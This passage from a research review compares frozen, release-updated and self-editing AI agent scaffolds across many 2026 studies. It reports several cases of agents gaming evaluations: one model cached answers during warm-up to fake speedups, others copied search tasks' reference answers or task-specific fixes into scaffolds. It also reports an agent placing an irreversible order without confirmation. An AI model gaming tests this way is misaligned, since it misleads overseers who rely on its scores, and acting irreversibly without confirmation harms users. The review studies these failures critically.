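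Definitions differ on whether the tools Live-SWE-agent writes while it works count as changes to the agent. Gao and colleagues and the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) count only lasting changes, which excludes these tools. Xia and colleagues call the agent self-evolving because its set of possible actions grows while it works. Krentsel and colleagues draw a more useful distinction. A scaffold can present its own tools to the model at every call, whereas the model has to keep track of and manage any script it has left in the working environment. By that standard, Live-SWE-agent's tools are products of its work, and its scaffold is unchanged.

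The result is therefore better evidence about what a frozen scaffold should permit than about whether to freeze one. An agent with a shell and a well-timed reminder can get some of the benefits of self-editing without being able to change its own loop. Results on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, suggest how large those benefits are when the alternative already has good tools. Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of the 731 problems, against 43.6% for SWE-agent, whose developers wrote its viewing and editing tools by hand. The difference is about 16 problems, and the two scaffolds differ in many other ways.

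Xia and colleagues propose going further by letting the agent change its prompt and workflow during a task and save useful tools for later tasks. A frozen scaffold could let the agent save tools if its memory rule allowed it, but changing the workflow would require letting the agent edit the scaffold.

### An agent that changes how it searches

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets its main agent rewrite the search procedure while the search is running. The system looks for programs that score well on some measure, such as a faster routine for a graphics processor or a better entry in a programming contest. It starts with an ordinary evolutionary search. The search picks an existing program, favouring those with high scores, has a worker agent write a variant of it, scores the variant and keeps the best programs.

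The agent edits its procedure in rounds. It first decides how many attempts to make before reviewing the results, and it keeps the procedure fixed during those attempts. It then reads the scores and failures and either continues unchanged or changes how it picks parents, what it tells the workers, what it remembers, how it measures progress or how its main loop runs. The record of programs and scores survives each change, so the agent can check whether the change helped and undo it if not. The agent cannot alter the official scorer or the budget of 100 attempts.

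These edits affect the prompts, memory rules and control code behind the agent's later model calls, so they are changes to its scaffold. Organon gets an official score after nearly every attempt, which many deployed agents do not, so we can't infer from its results whether self-editing works without good tests.

Ahmed and colleagues ran Organon once on each of 21 tasks, mostly with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and compared it with three other evolutionary search systems. On ten contest problems, its average score on private test cases was 20.5% above that of EvoX, the next best. It also did best on three of four GPU tasks but lost to two of the other systems on both geometry tasks.

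The agent revised itself in every run. It made its first revision after a median of four attempts and never later than the eighth. Between 2 and 22 revisions took effect per run, with a median of 11. To measure how much progress came after the first one, Ahmed and colleagues use

ρ = (f_T − f_k₀) / (f_T − f₀),

where f₀ is the starting program's score, f_k₀ the best score before the first revision and f_T the final best. On one graphics task, for example, the speed relative to a standard implementation rose from 0.97 to 1.58 before the first revision and to 3.29 by the end, so ρ = 1.71/2.32, or 0.74.

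On 14 of the 21 tasks, ρ was at least 0.7. In seven runs it was exactly 1, meaning that no program written under the original procedure beat the starting program and all the progress followed self-modification. Four of these runs were on contest problems, two on graphics tasks and one on a load-balancing task.

LayerNorm, one of the graphics runs, shows how an edit can make this kind of difference. Seven of the first eight programs failed, and the agent traced the failures to the benchmark's scoring code, which recognised programs written in Triton, a language for graphics processors, only if a certain import line had no indentation. One failed program ran 12.44 times as fast as the standard version once the line was moved. The agent added the rule to its workers' instructions, and the next round produced a program that was 15.98 times as fast. The edit very likely contributed to the improvement.

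### No run with a fixed procedure

Most of the other revisions are harder to judge, because Ahmed and colleagues did not run Organon with its original procedure held fixed. In the seven runs where ρ was 1, the agent changed the original procedure after only two to eight of its 100 budgeted attempts. A search that never revised itself might also have found most of its improvements in the much longer period that remained. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of a revision and later progress does not show that one caused the other, and they call for repeated runs and controlled tests of individual revisions.

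The three rival systems cannot serve as that control because they start from different procedures, and EvoX also revises parts of its search as it runs. Each system had the same maximum number of attempts, but Organon's revised loops could test and repair a program within a single attempt. On one contest problem, the agent compiled each program, tried it on ten public cases and allowed up to two rounds of repair before the official scoring. These extra steps may be a legitimate result of self-editing, but they make the amount of work per attempt unequal.

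The edits also introduced faults. On one task, a new rule for keeping programs worked backwards and kept the five weakest. The agent noticed and corrected it, and the final winner descended from a program that the faulty rule had discarded. In 12 runs the agent withdrew or reversed at least one earlier revision. In another run, it never noticed a sign error in its rule for choosing what to work on. Such mistakes only waste attempts in Organon, since it returns the best program found at any point, but in a deployed agent they would affect users.

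No two runs revised the same set of components. If that is because different problems need different procedures, a single scaffold frozen in advance will suit some of them badly. But a developer could have made many of the changes before deployment. The agent built its own measuring tools in 19 runs and changed how its workers divided tasks in 16. It discovered the Triton import rule separately in three runs, because nothing it learned on one task carried over to the next. Running the original procedure unchanged for all 100 attempts would show how much the revisions added, and starting new runs with the most common fixes in place would show how many revisions the agent still has to discover while it runs.

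## The case for updating in reviewed releases

Developers update most software after launch by collecting reports of what went wrong, repairing the code on their own machines, testing it and shipping a new version. Reviewed releases apply the same routine to an agent's scaffold, which stays frozen between releases.

Updating the scaffold in reviewed releases keeps the main benefits of freezing it, which are time to test and an earlier version to go back to. It also provides much of what people want from self-editing, because developers base the improvements on tasks, environments and complaints they could not have collected before launch.

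The price is delay. Suppose a flaw first appears at task s and a repaired scaffold h₁ replaces h₀ at task r. The wait costs

Σₜ [V(h₁, xₜ) − V(h₀, xₜ)], with t running from s to r − 1.

If the agent handles 100 tasks a day and the repair would prevent five failures among them, a two-week wait leads to about 70 more failed tasks and a one-day wait leads to five. A self-editing agent would not prevent all of these failures, since its first attempt at a repair may well be wrong.

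### From a complaint to a new version

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, built the whole cycle around OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services such as Slack and Discord. They argue that prompts and memory notes cannot repair some failures, because the fault is in the code that routes messages or tracks sessions. MOSS therefore edits OpenClaw's source code.

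1. A scheduled scan reads recent conversations and puts the weak stretches into a batch. A user who complains in the chat can add to it. By default a batch closes at eight items.
2. A separate coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, looks for the fault and writes a plan. A review step approves the plan or sends it back.
3. The coding agent writes the change, and a second review compares it with the plan.
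4. MOSS builds the new version and has it attempt the batch again, several times per task, in temporary containers cut off from the live assistant.
5. An evaluation scores four to seven points per task and compares them with the original conversations. MOSS then either declares the batch fixed, tries again, or concludes that the fault is beyond the model or beyond any change to the scaffold.
6. The assistant tells the user that a new version is ready. Nothing changes until the user authorises it.
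7. A supervising program outside the container restarts OpenClaw on the new version, with the user's sessions, memory and credentials intact. It checks the assistant's health every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. Three passes in a row confirm the update, and otherwise the program restores the last version known to work.

The rollback protects against a version that crashes, but it does little against one that starts cleanly and does worse work, because the health checks test only whether the program is running and responding. The trial runs repeat tasks that went badly, so they cannot reveal a regression on tasks that used to go well. User approval could catch some of these problems, but few users will read a change to the source code. The assistant also normally issues the update command on the user's behalf, so the approval step relies on the assistant waiting for an answer.

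Cai and colleagues tested MOSS on two office jobs, each in Chinese and English, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the model. One job was to find support tickets that had missed their deadlines, and the other was to trace failed restocking orders. The assistant had been bundling several lookups into one shell command and losing track of which result belonged to which item. MOSS changed three files, adding 177 lines that block such commands and attach a hint to results covering several items. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61, still below the passing score of 0.75.

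This is good evidence that the cycle can run from diagnosis to replacement, but weak evidence of how well the updated agent would do on new tasks, because the same four tasks were used for both the failure batch and the final test. Results were uneven even on those four, with the restocking job reaching 0.90 in English but only 0.46 in Chinese. Approval was also automatic, so the test doesn't show whether users would stop a bad update.

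### A rule against getting worse

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, worked on the regression problem in *Self-Harness*. They ran their loop on benchmarks rather than on a deployed product, but a release process could use the loop's acceptance test.

The loop begins by running the agent on a set of tasks and grouping the failures. Two runs that both time out go into different groups if one was waiting for a long download and the other kept repeating a failed command, because they need different repairs. The same model that does the tasks then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group. The loop tests every edit on set A, whose failures the proposer has seen, and on set B, whose records it never sees. If Δ_A and Δ_B are the changes in the number of passes, the loop accepts an edit only when

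Δ_A ≥ 0, Δ_B ≥ 0 and max(Δ_A, Δ_B) > 0.

An edit that gains ten passes on set A and loses one on set B therefore fails. If several edits succeed in the same round, the loop merges them and starts the next round from the combined version.

The accepted edits are short and easy to read. One requires MiniMax M2.5 to stop and review its progress after 50 tool messages, and another prohibits Qwen3.5 from repeating a failed command unchanged. Pass rates on set B before and after the edits were as follows:

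| Benchmark | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.5% to 61.9% | 23.8% to 38.1% | 42.9% to 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.8% to 40.9% | 18.2% to 39.4% | 48.5% to 50.0% |
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 45.6% to 55.0% | 20.0% to 44.4% | 41.1% to 77.8% |

All nine combinations improved, some by a lot, but GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench is one extra pass in 66 attempts. Zhang and colleagues call set B "held-out", but an edit had to do well enough on it to be accepted, so these scores are probably a little too high. They also started from a deliberately minimal scaffold, and a mature product would have less to fix.

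The rule also compares only totals, so an edit that repairs four tasks in a set and breaks three others will pass. A company whose customers rely on those three would want a task-by-task comparison. A useless edit can pass by luck, which is why some later systems use statistical tests. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that higher-stakes changes need a stricter test.

### Whether a second round builds on the first

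When a product is updated regularly, each update needs to preserve earlier improvements. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether agent optimizers do this, using hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. All three work for RELAI, whose method performed best, so the comparison isn't independent.

Wang and colleagues gave the same starting agent, running GPT-5.5, to three optimisers. GEPA rewrites the prompt after a model analyses earlier runs. Meta-Harness edits scaffold code, using the full record of earlier candidates. RELAI-VCL can edit prompts, tools, memory and code, and during its search it rejects any candidate that breaks something the agent could already do. In the first round, each method had 200 trial runs to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then added ten new tasks and scored the agents on all 22 before any further optimisation.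 In the second round, each method had another 200 runs to improve its own agent on the full set.

| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, before round two | New tasks alone, before round two | All 22 tasks, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.5% | 56.8% | 10 of 20 attempts | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 7 of 20 | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 14 of 20 | 59.1% |
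| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 13 of 20 | 77.3% |

The fourth column can be calculated from the percentages because each agent attempted each task twice. Meta-Harness scored well above the baseline on the full set, at 68.2% against 56.8%, and on the new tasks alone it passed one more attempt than RELAI-VCL. The paper's summary of results is therefore wrong to call RELAI-VCL's transfer to unseen tasks the only positive one.

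GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, and the additions included three lessons that named particular benchmark tasks and gave fixes for them. These lessons helped on the 12 original tasks but not on the new ones. A person reading the prompt before release would have quickly spotted them. After the second round, the prompt had 195 lines and GEPA's score rose to 72.7%, but no unseen tasks were left by then, so nobody can tell how much of that gain came from more memorisation.

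In Meta-Harness's second round, every candidate did worse than the existing agent, but the final score of 59.1% is for one of those candidates. A release process that kept the old version unless the new one was better would have stayed at 68.2%. The drop is therefore a good argument for an acceptance test, but it is weak evidence about whether Meta-Harness can improve an agent a second time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that gains built up only when the search itself guarded against regressions. Their results fit that conclusion, but the differences are small. RELAI-VCL gained two passes in 44 attempts in its second round, and it led Meta-Harness by two passes before that round. The methods also differ in what they can edit, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the guard. Some of RELAI-VCL's edits also make the agent look for test scripts before it declares a task finished, which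 probably helps more on a benchmark than in work that has no test scripts.

They acknowledge a larger obstacle, which is that a developer often has one record of a production failure, an incomplete account of what went wrong and no way to reproduce it. MOSS can replay the user's request, but its trial containers lack the user's stored files and live traffic, so a failure that depends on them may not recur. A running agent can at least retry the failed step in the real environment.

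A single version for everyone may also stop improving. In *HarnessX* (2026), an automated loop revised scaffolds using records of earlier runs. When it maintained only one scaffold, it made no lasting progress on GAIA, a varied set of assistant tasks. When it kept separate variants for different tasks, it gained 13.6 points over 15 rounds. A vendor could also release several variants, though each would need its own tests.

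### Who writes the update

An advocate of self-editing might reply that the agent doing the work understands its own failures best. If so, having an outside process write the updates would lose some of that understanding, even when speed didn't matter. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this claim by separating the model that does the tasks from the model that writes the updates.

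After each batch of tasks, a writer model read the records and revised the working agent's skills. On one benchmark, it also revised the agent's prompts and memories. Seven models each served as the writer for the same three working agents. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2.3. On one SkillsBench task, both models wrote skills with essentially the same sequence of steps, and either skill raised an Opus 4.6 agent's score from 0.67 to 1.0.

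On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, updates written by Qwen3-235B added only 0.6 points, while the best writer's added at most 3.7. That 3.1-point gap is not negligible when the gains are this small. But Qwen3-235B was the best writer on SWE-bench Verified, where its updates added 8.2 points. No model was consistently better at writing updates, and general ability did not predict which models would write better ones.

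The ability to use an update varied much more between models. Lin and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 loaded at least one skill in about 96% of its SkillsBench runs and followed the loaded skill in 76% of those. Qwen3-32B loaded one in 25% of runs and followed it in 14%. A release therefore needs testing with the model that will run it, since good instructions may not help a model that doesn't load them.

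These results remove much of the reason to require the working agent to write its own updates to skills and similar text. They don't answer the question for control code, which the study didn't change. The study shows that another model can write the updates when it can read the working agent's records, as every writer in the study could. It doesn't show what happens when useful evidence is never logged.

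### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Regulators of physical products have faced the same choice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a manufacturer changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement would make frequent improvements to AI software slow and expensive. A manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA review specified changes once, together with the original device.

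The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one. The December 2024 version it replaced specifies that the tests' acceptance criteria should be set beforehand. It adds that a significant change outside the plan would probably need a new submission, and that departing from the plan could expose the manufacturer to legal action. The guidance itself is not binding.

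RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a research letter covering 2023 to 2025, which found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Much of that period came before the first final guidance, so the low use may partly reflect how new the rules were.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Under Recital 128, this exemption can cover a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

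Scaffold edits may well fall under these rules. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, lists agent scaffolding and revised system prompts among the changes that could affect a system's compliance. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

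Both regulators let a product change, but they want the limits of change, and the evidence for staying within them, settled beforehand. A vendor could plausibly describe a monthly revision of a search tool and the tests it must pass. A memory that grows under a fixed rule might also qualify. Open-ended self-editing fits this requirement badly, because the vendor would have to describe changes that nobody has yet proposed.

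Reviewers who approve each product's changes separately can still miss how a change to one product affects another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also shifts its ratings, which may make the alarms worse even though nobody changed the alarm system. Agents that pass work to one another could have the same problem after a well-tested release.

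### Work that ends before the next release

Faster releases reduce the harm from delay but can't eliminate it. The coding agent with the forty-minute test suite may lose two hours on a single bug. By the time someone has read the log, changed the retry loop and tested the change, the agent will have either fixed the bug or given up.

Two scaffold edits in *BOXBOX* (2026), a study of agents on long performance-tuning tasks, show how a release can come too late. One added an instruction for an agent that was speeding up n8n, a workflow program, to aim its next experiment at the overhead of database statements. That advice could help midway through the job but would be of little use to anyone afterwards. The other, on a Rust task, made the scaffold recover the session when the shell closed instead of producing an error. A release is a good way to deliver that repair, which would benefit any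 later user, but it would not have helped the run that hit the error.

A long task could in principle receive a reviewed update while it is still running. MOSS keeps the user's sessions and memory through an update, so a two-week job could get a reviewed scaffold on its third day. The release cycle can't help a task that finishes before the review does, or one that needs a change no other task will ever need.

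## Do scaffolds found by search work on tasks the search never saw?

When a developer freezes a scaffold, every later user gets whatever the search found. Let b be the scaffold the search started from and h₀ the one it produced. The search was worth running only if

V(h₀, x) − V(b, x)

is positive on average over the tasks x that arrive after release. The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer results were mixed. Newer studies freeze the searched scaffold and score it on held-out tasks, and the outcomes range from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 24.

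### No gain on Terminal-Bench

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang and colleagues divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing among candidate scaffolds and 34 for the final test. They searched with Agentic Harness Engineering, in which a model repeatedly reads the run records, edits the scaffold and tries the new version on the search tasks. The starting scaffold's only tool was a shell.

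On the 34 test tasks, the three models' average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Each figure averages two runs, so each gain or loss amounts to about one success in 68 attempts. Wang and colleagues compared repeated attempts with scaffold search on the full benchmark, giving each five runs per task. Five independent attempts with the original scaffold solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, while the five versions from a scaffold search solved 79.0%.

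Wang and colleagues interpret this result as severe overfitting, a stronger claim than their numbers support. Overfitting requires a large gain on the search tasks that disappears on other tasks. In their companion experiment, which used the same 89 tasks for searching and scoring, success on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The search may have found very little that helped. The test is also so small that it could easily have missed a true gain of three points.

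They also suggest that Terminal-Bench may be a poor benchmark for finding scaffold improvements. Current models already score well on it, and the remaining failures may be due to the model rather than the scaffold. A shell and a basic prompt may be enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. Developers may also have trained their models for this benchmark.

### The same benchmark with other searches

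Two other studies used Terminal-Bench 2.1 and got different results. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) started from a 49-line scaffold containing a short prompt, a shell tool and a loop. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. The same model, running on the same scaffold, then read the full records of those attempts and rewrote the scaffold's code. Xu froze the last version and scored it on held-out tasks.

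*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) used no benchmark tasks in its search. An agent edits a copy of itself, and that copy reads the records of earlier editing sessions before making the next round of edits. A later agent can therefore repair a clumsy tool that got in the way of an earlier session. The researchers ran two lines of agents for ten generations each and froze the last agent in each line before testing it.

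| Search | Model doing the tasks | New tasks | Starting scaffold | Searched scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average of three | 34 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Xu | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29 | 66.7% | 84.7% (mean of three searches) |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 43.8% | 55.1% and 44.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89 | 65.2% | 73.0% and 71.9% |

A better scaffold can therefore raise Terminal-Bench scores, at least with some models. Xu also ran nine smaller searches on Terminal-Bench alone, and all nine produced scaffolds that beat the starting one on the held-out tasks, though one did so by a single attempt. An insensitive benchmark explains the flat result only partly, if at all. The cause is still unclear because the studies differ in their models, search procedures and held-out tasks, and none ran another's search on its own split.

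SelfSearch is useful evidence because its agents had no benchmark tasks to memorise. Yang and colleagues tested them on Terminal-Bench and two SWE-bench variants. In all six combinations of model family and benchmark, the average score of the two final agents beat the starting agent's score by between about 1 and 7 points. One of the final agents did worse than the starting agent on SWE-bench Multilingual, by one task in 60.

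The search started from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's bare agent and again produced tools for replacing a piece of text and viewing a range of lines. The final agents used the line viewer on more than a third of the benchmark tasks. The GPT agents also had a tool for reading the records of editing sessions but never used it on a benchmark task.

### Other exams and other rooms

The largest gain on new tasks comes from mathematics. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to run machine-learning experiments, then gave it the different task of writing a better scaffold for GPT-4.1-nano, a small fixed model. The search used the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. It could change the scaffold's prompts, its checking and voting steps, and how it extracted an answer. The scaffold could call the small model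 at most ten times per problem.

Du and colleagues froze the chosen scaffold and tested it on the exams of 2023, 2024 and 2026. Accuracy rose 23.7 points, from 20.0% to 43.7%, nearly matching the 25.6-point gain on the exam used for the search. On the 2026 exam, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 44.4%. GPT-4.1-nano cannot have memorized those answers, because the exam is newer than the model.

Some of this improvement comes from extra computing, since the frozen scaffold makes 8.4 calls per problem and the original made one. How a scaffold uses its calls also seems to matter. A scaffold written by an earlier version of MLExpert reached 38.1% with 3.5 calls, while a majority vote over five answers reached only 24.8%, though a vote over eight or nine would have been a closer comparison with the frozen scaffold. The model doing the search matters too. MLExpert's untrained base model produced a scaffold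 that scored 23.3%, and another model of the same size produced one that scored 18.5%, slightly below the starting point.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain on unseen household tasks, but its agent edits the model's weights and not the scaffold, so the result applies to scaffolds only by analogy. The agent, a 27-billion-parameter model, does chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house. Between stretches of work, it searches its own records for a fault, makes a small change to its weights and compares the changed model with the unchanged one on practice tasks. It keeps the change only if it also holds up on 256 practice tasks set aside beforehand.

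The agent kept one change in four sessions. On held-out tasks, its completion rate rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, a gain of 3.6 points with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.2. The rate rose from 45.8% to 48.4% in familiar rooms and from 37.8% to 42.2% in new rooms. The change clearly helps in new rooms, but the intervals for the two gains overlap, so there is no good reason to think it helps more there than in familiar rooms.

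The change carried over because it addressed a fault that occurred in every kind of room. Before the change, 46% of the model's replies hit a 512-token limit before naming any action, which wasted the step. The limit is part of the scaffold, so a developer might have fixed much of the fault by raising it, though replies would have been longer. In the fourth session, another change looked good in the agent's own tests but failed on the 256 reserved tasks, and the agent withdrew it.

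*EMHO* (2026) addresses the scaffold question more directly, because it searches for scaffolds for navigation and manipulation agents and keeps the model fixed. The scaffolds it found beat the original on tasks held out from the search. In several runs, however, later rounds kept or raised the score on the search tasks while the held-out score levelled off or fell. A developer who ships the last version, or the one with the best search score, may therefore ship a worse scaffold than one found earlier.

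### Repairs that carry over

Xu's records show that gains on new tasks came from edits that fixed problems in the starting scaffold. That scaffold put the full output of every command into the model's next input, so one careless search could print millions of characters, exceed the model's input limit and end the run. Commands could also hang until the task ran out of time. Within the first two rounds, all four models Xu tested edited the scaffold to shorten long outputs, set time limits for commands and add some way to compress a long history. Three of them also added a check that the agent had delivered its work before it stopped.

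Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on held-out tasks came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out, and its share of wrong answers did not fall. But more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from tasks it had previously finished but got wrong, so a scaffold found by search can sometimes do more than prevent crashes and timeouts.

Xu also tried the GPT-5.6 Sol scaffold on five benchmarks the search had never used, and the average score rose from 58.5% to 70.9%. Most of that gain came from avoiding one fault on one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, which asks research questions about a collection of roughly 100,000 web pages. The starting scaffold crashed on 65 of its 100 tasks because of long outputs. The scaffold found by search answered 57 of those 65 correctly, and the benchmark score rose from 34% to 90%. On the other four benchmarks the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

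Good hand-built scaffolds already handle long outputs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, scored 93% on BrowseComp-Plus with the same model. On the five benchmarks used in the search, the scaffolds found for three of Xu's four models scored within about a point of Codex or Claude Code. With more generous settings, a SelfSearch agent solved 73 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Codex, the best of nine scaffolds in a public comparison, solved the same number. *DarwinX* (2026) searched on 94 terminal tasks, froze the scaffold and tested it on 41 others. The frozen scaffold solved 28 of them, and Claude Code solved 27 with the same model.

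Much of the gain that carries over to new tasks therefore comes from raising a bare scaffold to about the level of a good commercial one. Developers who already have a good scaffold can expect a smaller gain, but search is valuable to those who don't, especially since the search that found the SelfSearch agent that tied with Codex cost $4.03.

### From one programming language to another

In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SelfSearch, measured how much of a scaffold is specific to the programming language it was found with. They ran the same search separately for eight languages and three models. Each search used 20 bug-fixing tasks and ran for three rounds, and each test used 50 other tasks in the same language.

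The searched scaffolds beat the bare starting scaffold in most of the 24 combinations, and they matched or beat mini-SWE-agent in 14. Results on Python tasks did not improve with any model, and GPT-5-mini improved little in any language. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how rarely those runs contained mistakes that a simple rule could prevent, such as submitting code that does not compile. Such mistakes appeared in 5.6% of Python runs, the lowest rate of any language, and GPT-5-mini seldom made them. GPT-5-mini was the weakest of the three models, but it failed because it looked in the wrong place or wrote the wrong fix, which no rule in a prompt corrects.

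They then moved five of the scaffolds, unchanged, from one language to another, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash throughout. To measure how much of the benefit survived, they used

ρ = (u − m) / (n − m),

where m is the bare scaffold's score in the new language, n the score of a scaffold searched in that language, and u the score of the transplanted one. A value of 1 means that the transplant works as well as a native scaffold, and a negative value means that it does harm.

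The transplanted scaffold helped in 18 of 20 pairs, with an average ρ of 0.63, but did worse than the native scaffold in 14. Each setting had only one run, so the individual values are rough. The worst result, −2.30, came from using a JavaScript scaffold on TypeScript. The scaffold required the agent to run the failing test before submitting but had no rule about compiling, because JavaScript doesn't need that step. The omission did no harm in C++, where running a test requires building the program first. But TypeScript's test tools often skip the type check, so the agent could pass its own tests and submit code that failed the final grading.

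The text of the scaffolds shows the same split, with 20% to 40% of each one naming something specific to its language, such as a build command or the test folder. When Yang and colleagues reduced the lessons to ten general guidelines without such details, these matched the native scaffolds in Go and JavaScript but kept only 48% to 68% of the gain in TypeScript, C++ and Java.

One of the rules that carried over well to held-out tasks could make an agent worse at real company work. Agents often lost credit for a correct fix because they had edited a test file that the benchmark's hidden tests also needed to change, so the searches produced rules against editing test files. Such rules help on any held-out task graded the same way, but in a real company, a good bug fix often includes a new test. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark don't reveal this problem.

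### Lessons tied to particular tasks

Some edits fail on new tasks because they are specific to the tasks used in the search. In one of Xu's exploratory runs, the model rewrote the scaffold after every 12 attempts at GAIA2, a benchmark of errands in simulated phone apps. The model copied the text and reference answers of some search tasks into the scaffold's code. The score on search tasks rose from 31.7% to 55.0%, while the score on held-out tasks rose only from 44% to 47%. With 24 attempts per round, the search score reached only 48.3%, but the held-out score reached 54%. GEPA's prompt in RELAI's two-round comparison had a similar fault.

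An edit can also look general but rest on too few cases. After the main experiment, Xu gave the GPT-5.6 Sol scaffold two more rounds on a new benchmark, mixed with a few old tasks to guard against regressions. In one of the old tasks, the agent asked the user a question, got no reply and then placed an order it could not undo. The model responded by adding a rule that ends the task once the agent has sent the user a message. But GAIA2 includes a category of tasks in which the situation changes after the first message and the agent has to keep working. None of the old tasks in that round came from this category. The scaffold had solved 8 of 20 held-out tasks in the category before the rule was added, and it solved none afterward.

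GPT-5.6 Luna did worse over the main five rounds, with its average on held-out tasks ending 9.2 points below the starting scaffold (95% interval 4.8 to 13.8 points). Its method of compressing the history could delete the user's request, which left the agent inspecting its environment until time ran out. Luna attributed these long runs to pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Xu's loop accepted any version that ran, without comparing its score with the previous version's. Even a rough comparison would probably have stopped a decline this large.

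In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), the benefit shrank as tasks became less similar to those used in the search. Claude Opus 4.8 revised a scaffold over four rounds on three tasks that required making computer systems run faster. The frozen scaffold then scored 0.12 higher on those tasks and 0.06 higher on others of the same kind, on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-5.5, the gain on that kind of task was 0.03. On unrelated kinds of work, there was no clear gain.

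The same study had models write down lessons from one task and use them on another. Reading notes doesn't change an agent's scaffold, but the results were similar. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lessons were to check constraints, verify results and return to an earlier version when a change failed. Without these lessons, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. Claude Opus 4.7 carried over a trick for storing and reusing results, then spent six rounds applying it to inputs that almost never repeated. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lesson was a way to cheat. Its program computed the answer during a warm-up period and returned the stored result during the timed run, which raised the score without making the program faster. Cheating can therefore transfer between tasks too, and it will look like an improvement in held-out scores unless someone reads the runs.

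### Why some searches transfer and others don't

A search can produce a large gain on new tasks when the original scaffold often fails for a reason that has little to do with the task, and the new tasks trigger the same failure. This fits the results on BrowseComp-Plus, where two thirds of the runs had been crashing, and the lack of any gain in Python. Before running a search, a developer can check for such failures with little effort by reading a sample of failed runs and counting how many a general rule or a better tool would have saved.

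Which model writes the edits seems to matter more for control code than for written advice. Lin and colleagues found that strong and weak models wrote about equally useful skills. In Xu's study, which allowed changes to any part of the scaffold, the stronger model in each family gained more, and Luna damaged its own scaffold. In SelfSearch, where GPT-5.6 Sol made the edits, Luna's results improved or held level on all three benchmarks. These studies differ in too many ways to settle the point, but the reason may be that an agent can often easily ignore a bad skill, while a bad history-compression routine affects every run.

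An acceptance test can catch bad edits only if it has enough tasks and they cover the kinds of work that matter. The ten validation tasks in Wang and colleagues' experiment were probably too few to distinguish a slightly better scaffold from one that scored well by chance.

Poor transfer weakens the case for freezing one scaffold and giving it to everybody, but it does not show that agents would do better by editing their scaffolds in deployment. An agent that changes its scaffold after one task and keeps the change for the next has the same transfer problem, and it bases the change on less evidence than any of these searches used. A change made for a single task and then discarded avoids the problem, and Wang and colleagues found large gains from task-specific edits in long games.

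When a scaffold transfers poorly, developers can also run a new search for each kind of work and freeze the scaffold it finds. Yang and colleagues needed only 20 tasks per language to find scaffolds that usually beat a transferred one. A company with a few dozen typical tasks and a reliable way to score them could do the same before deploying an agent.

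## Which gains need information that only deployment supplies?

A single scaffold can suit some tasks badly because the tasks differ in ways the developer already knows. For example, TypeScript and JavaScript call for different checks before an agent submits a fix, and a developer can write a scaffold for each before release. A scaffold can also fall short because nobody knew a relevant fact before deployment, for instance that one customer's full test suite takes forty minutes.

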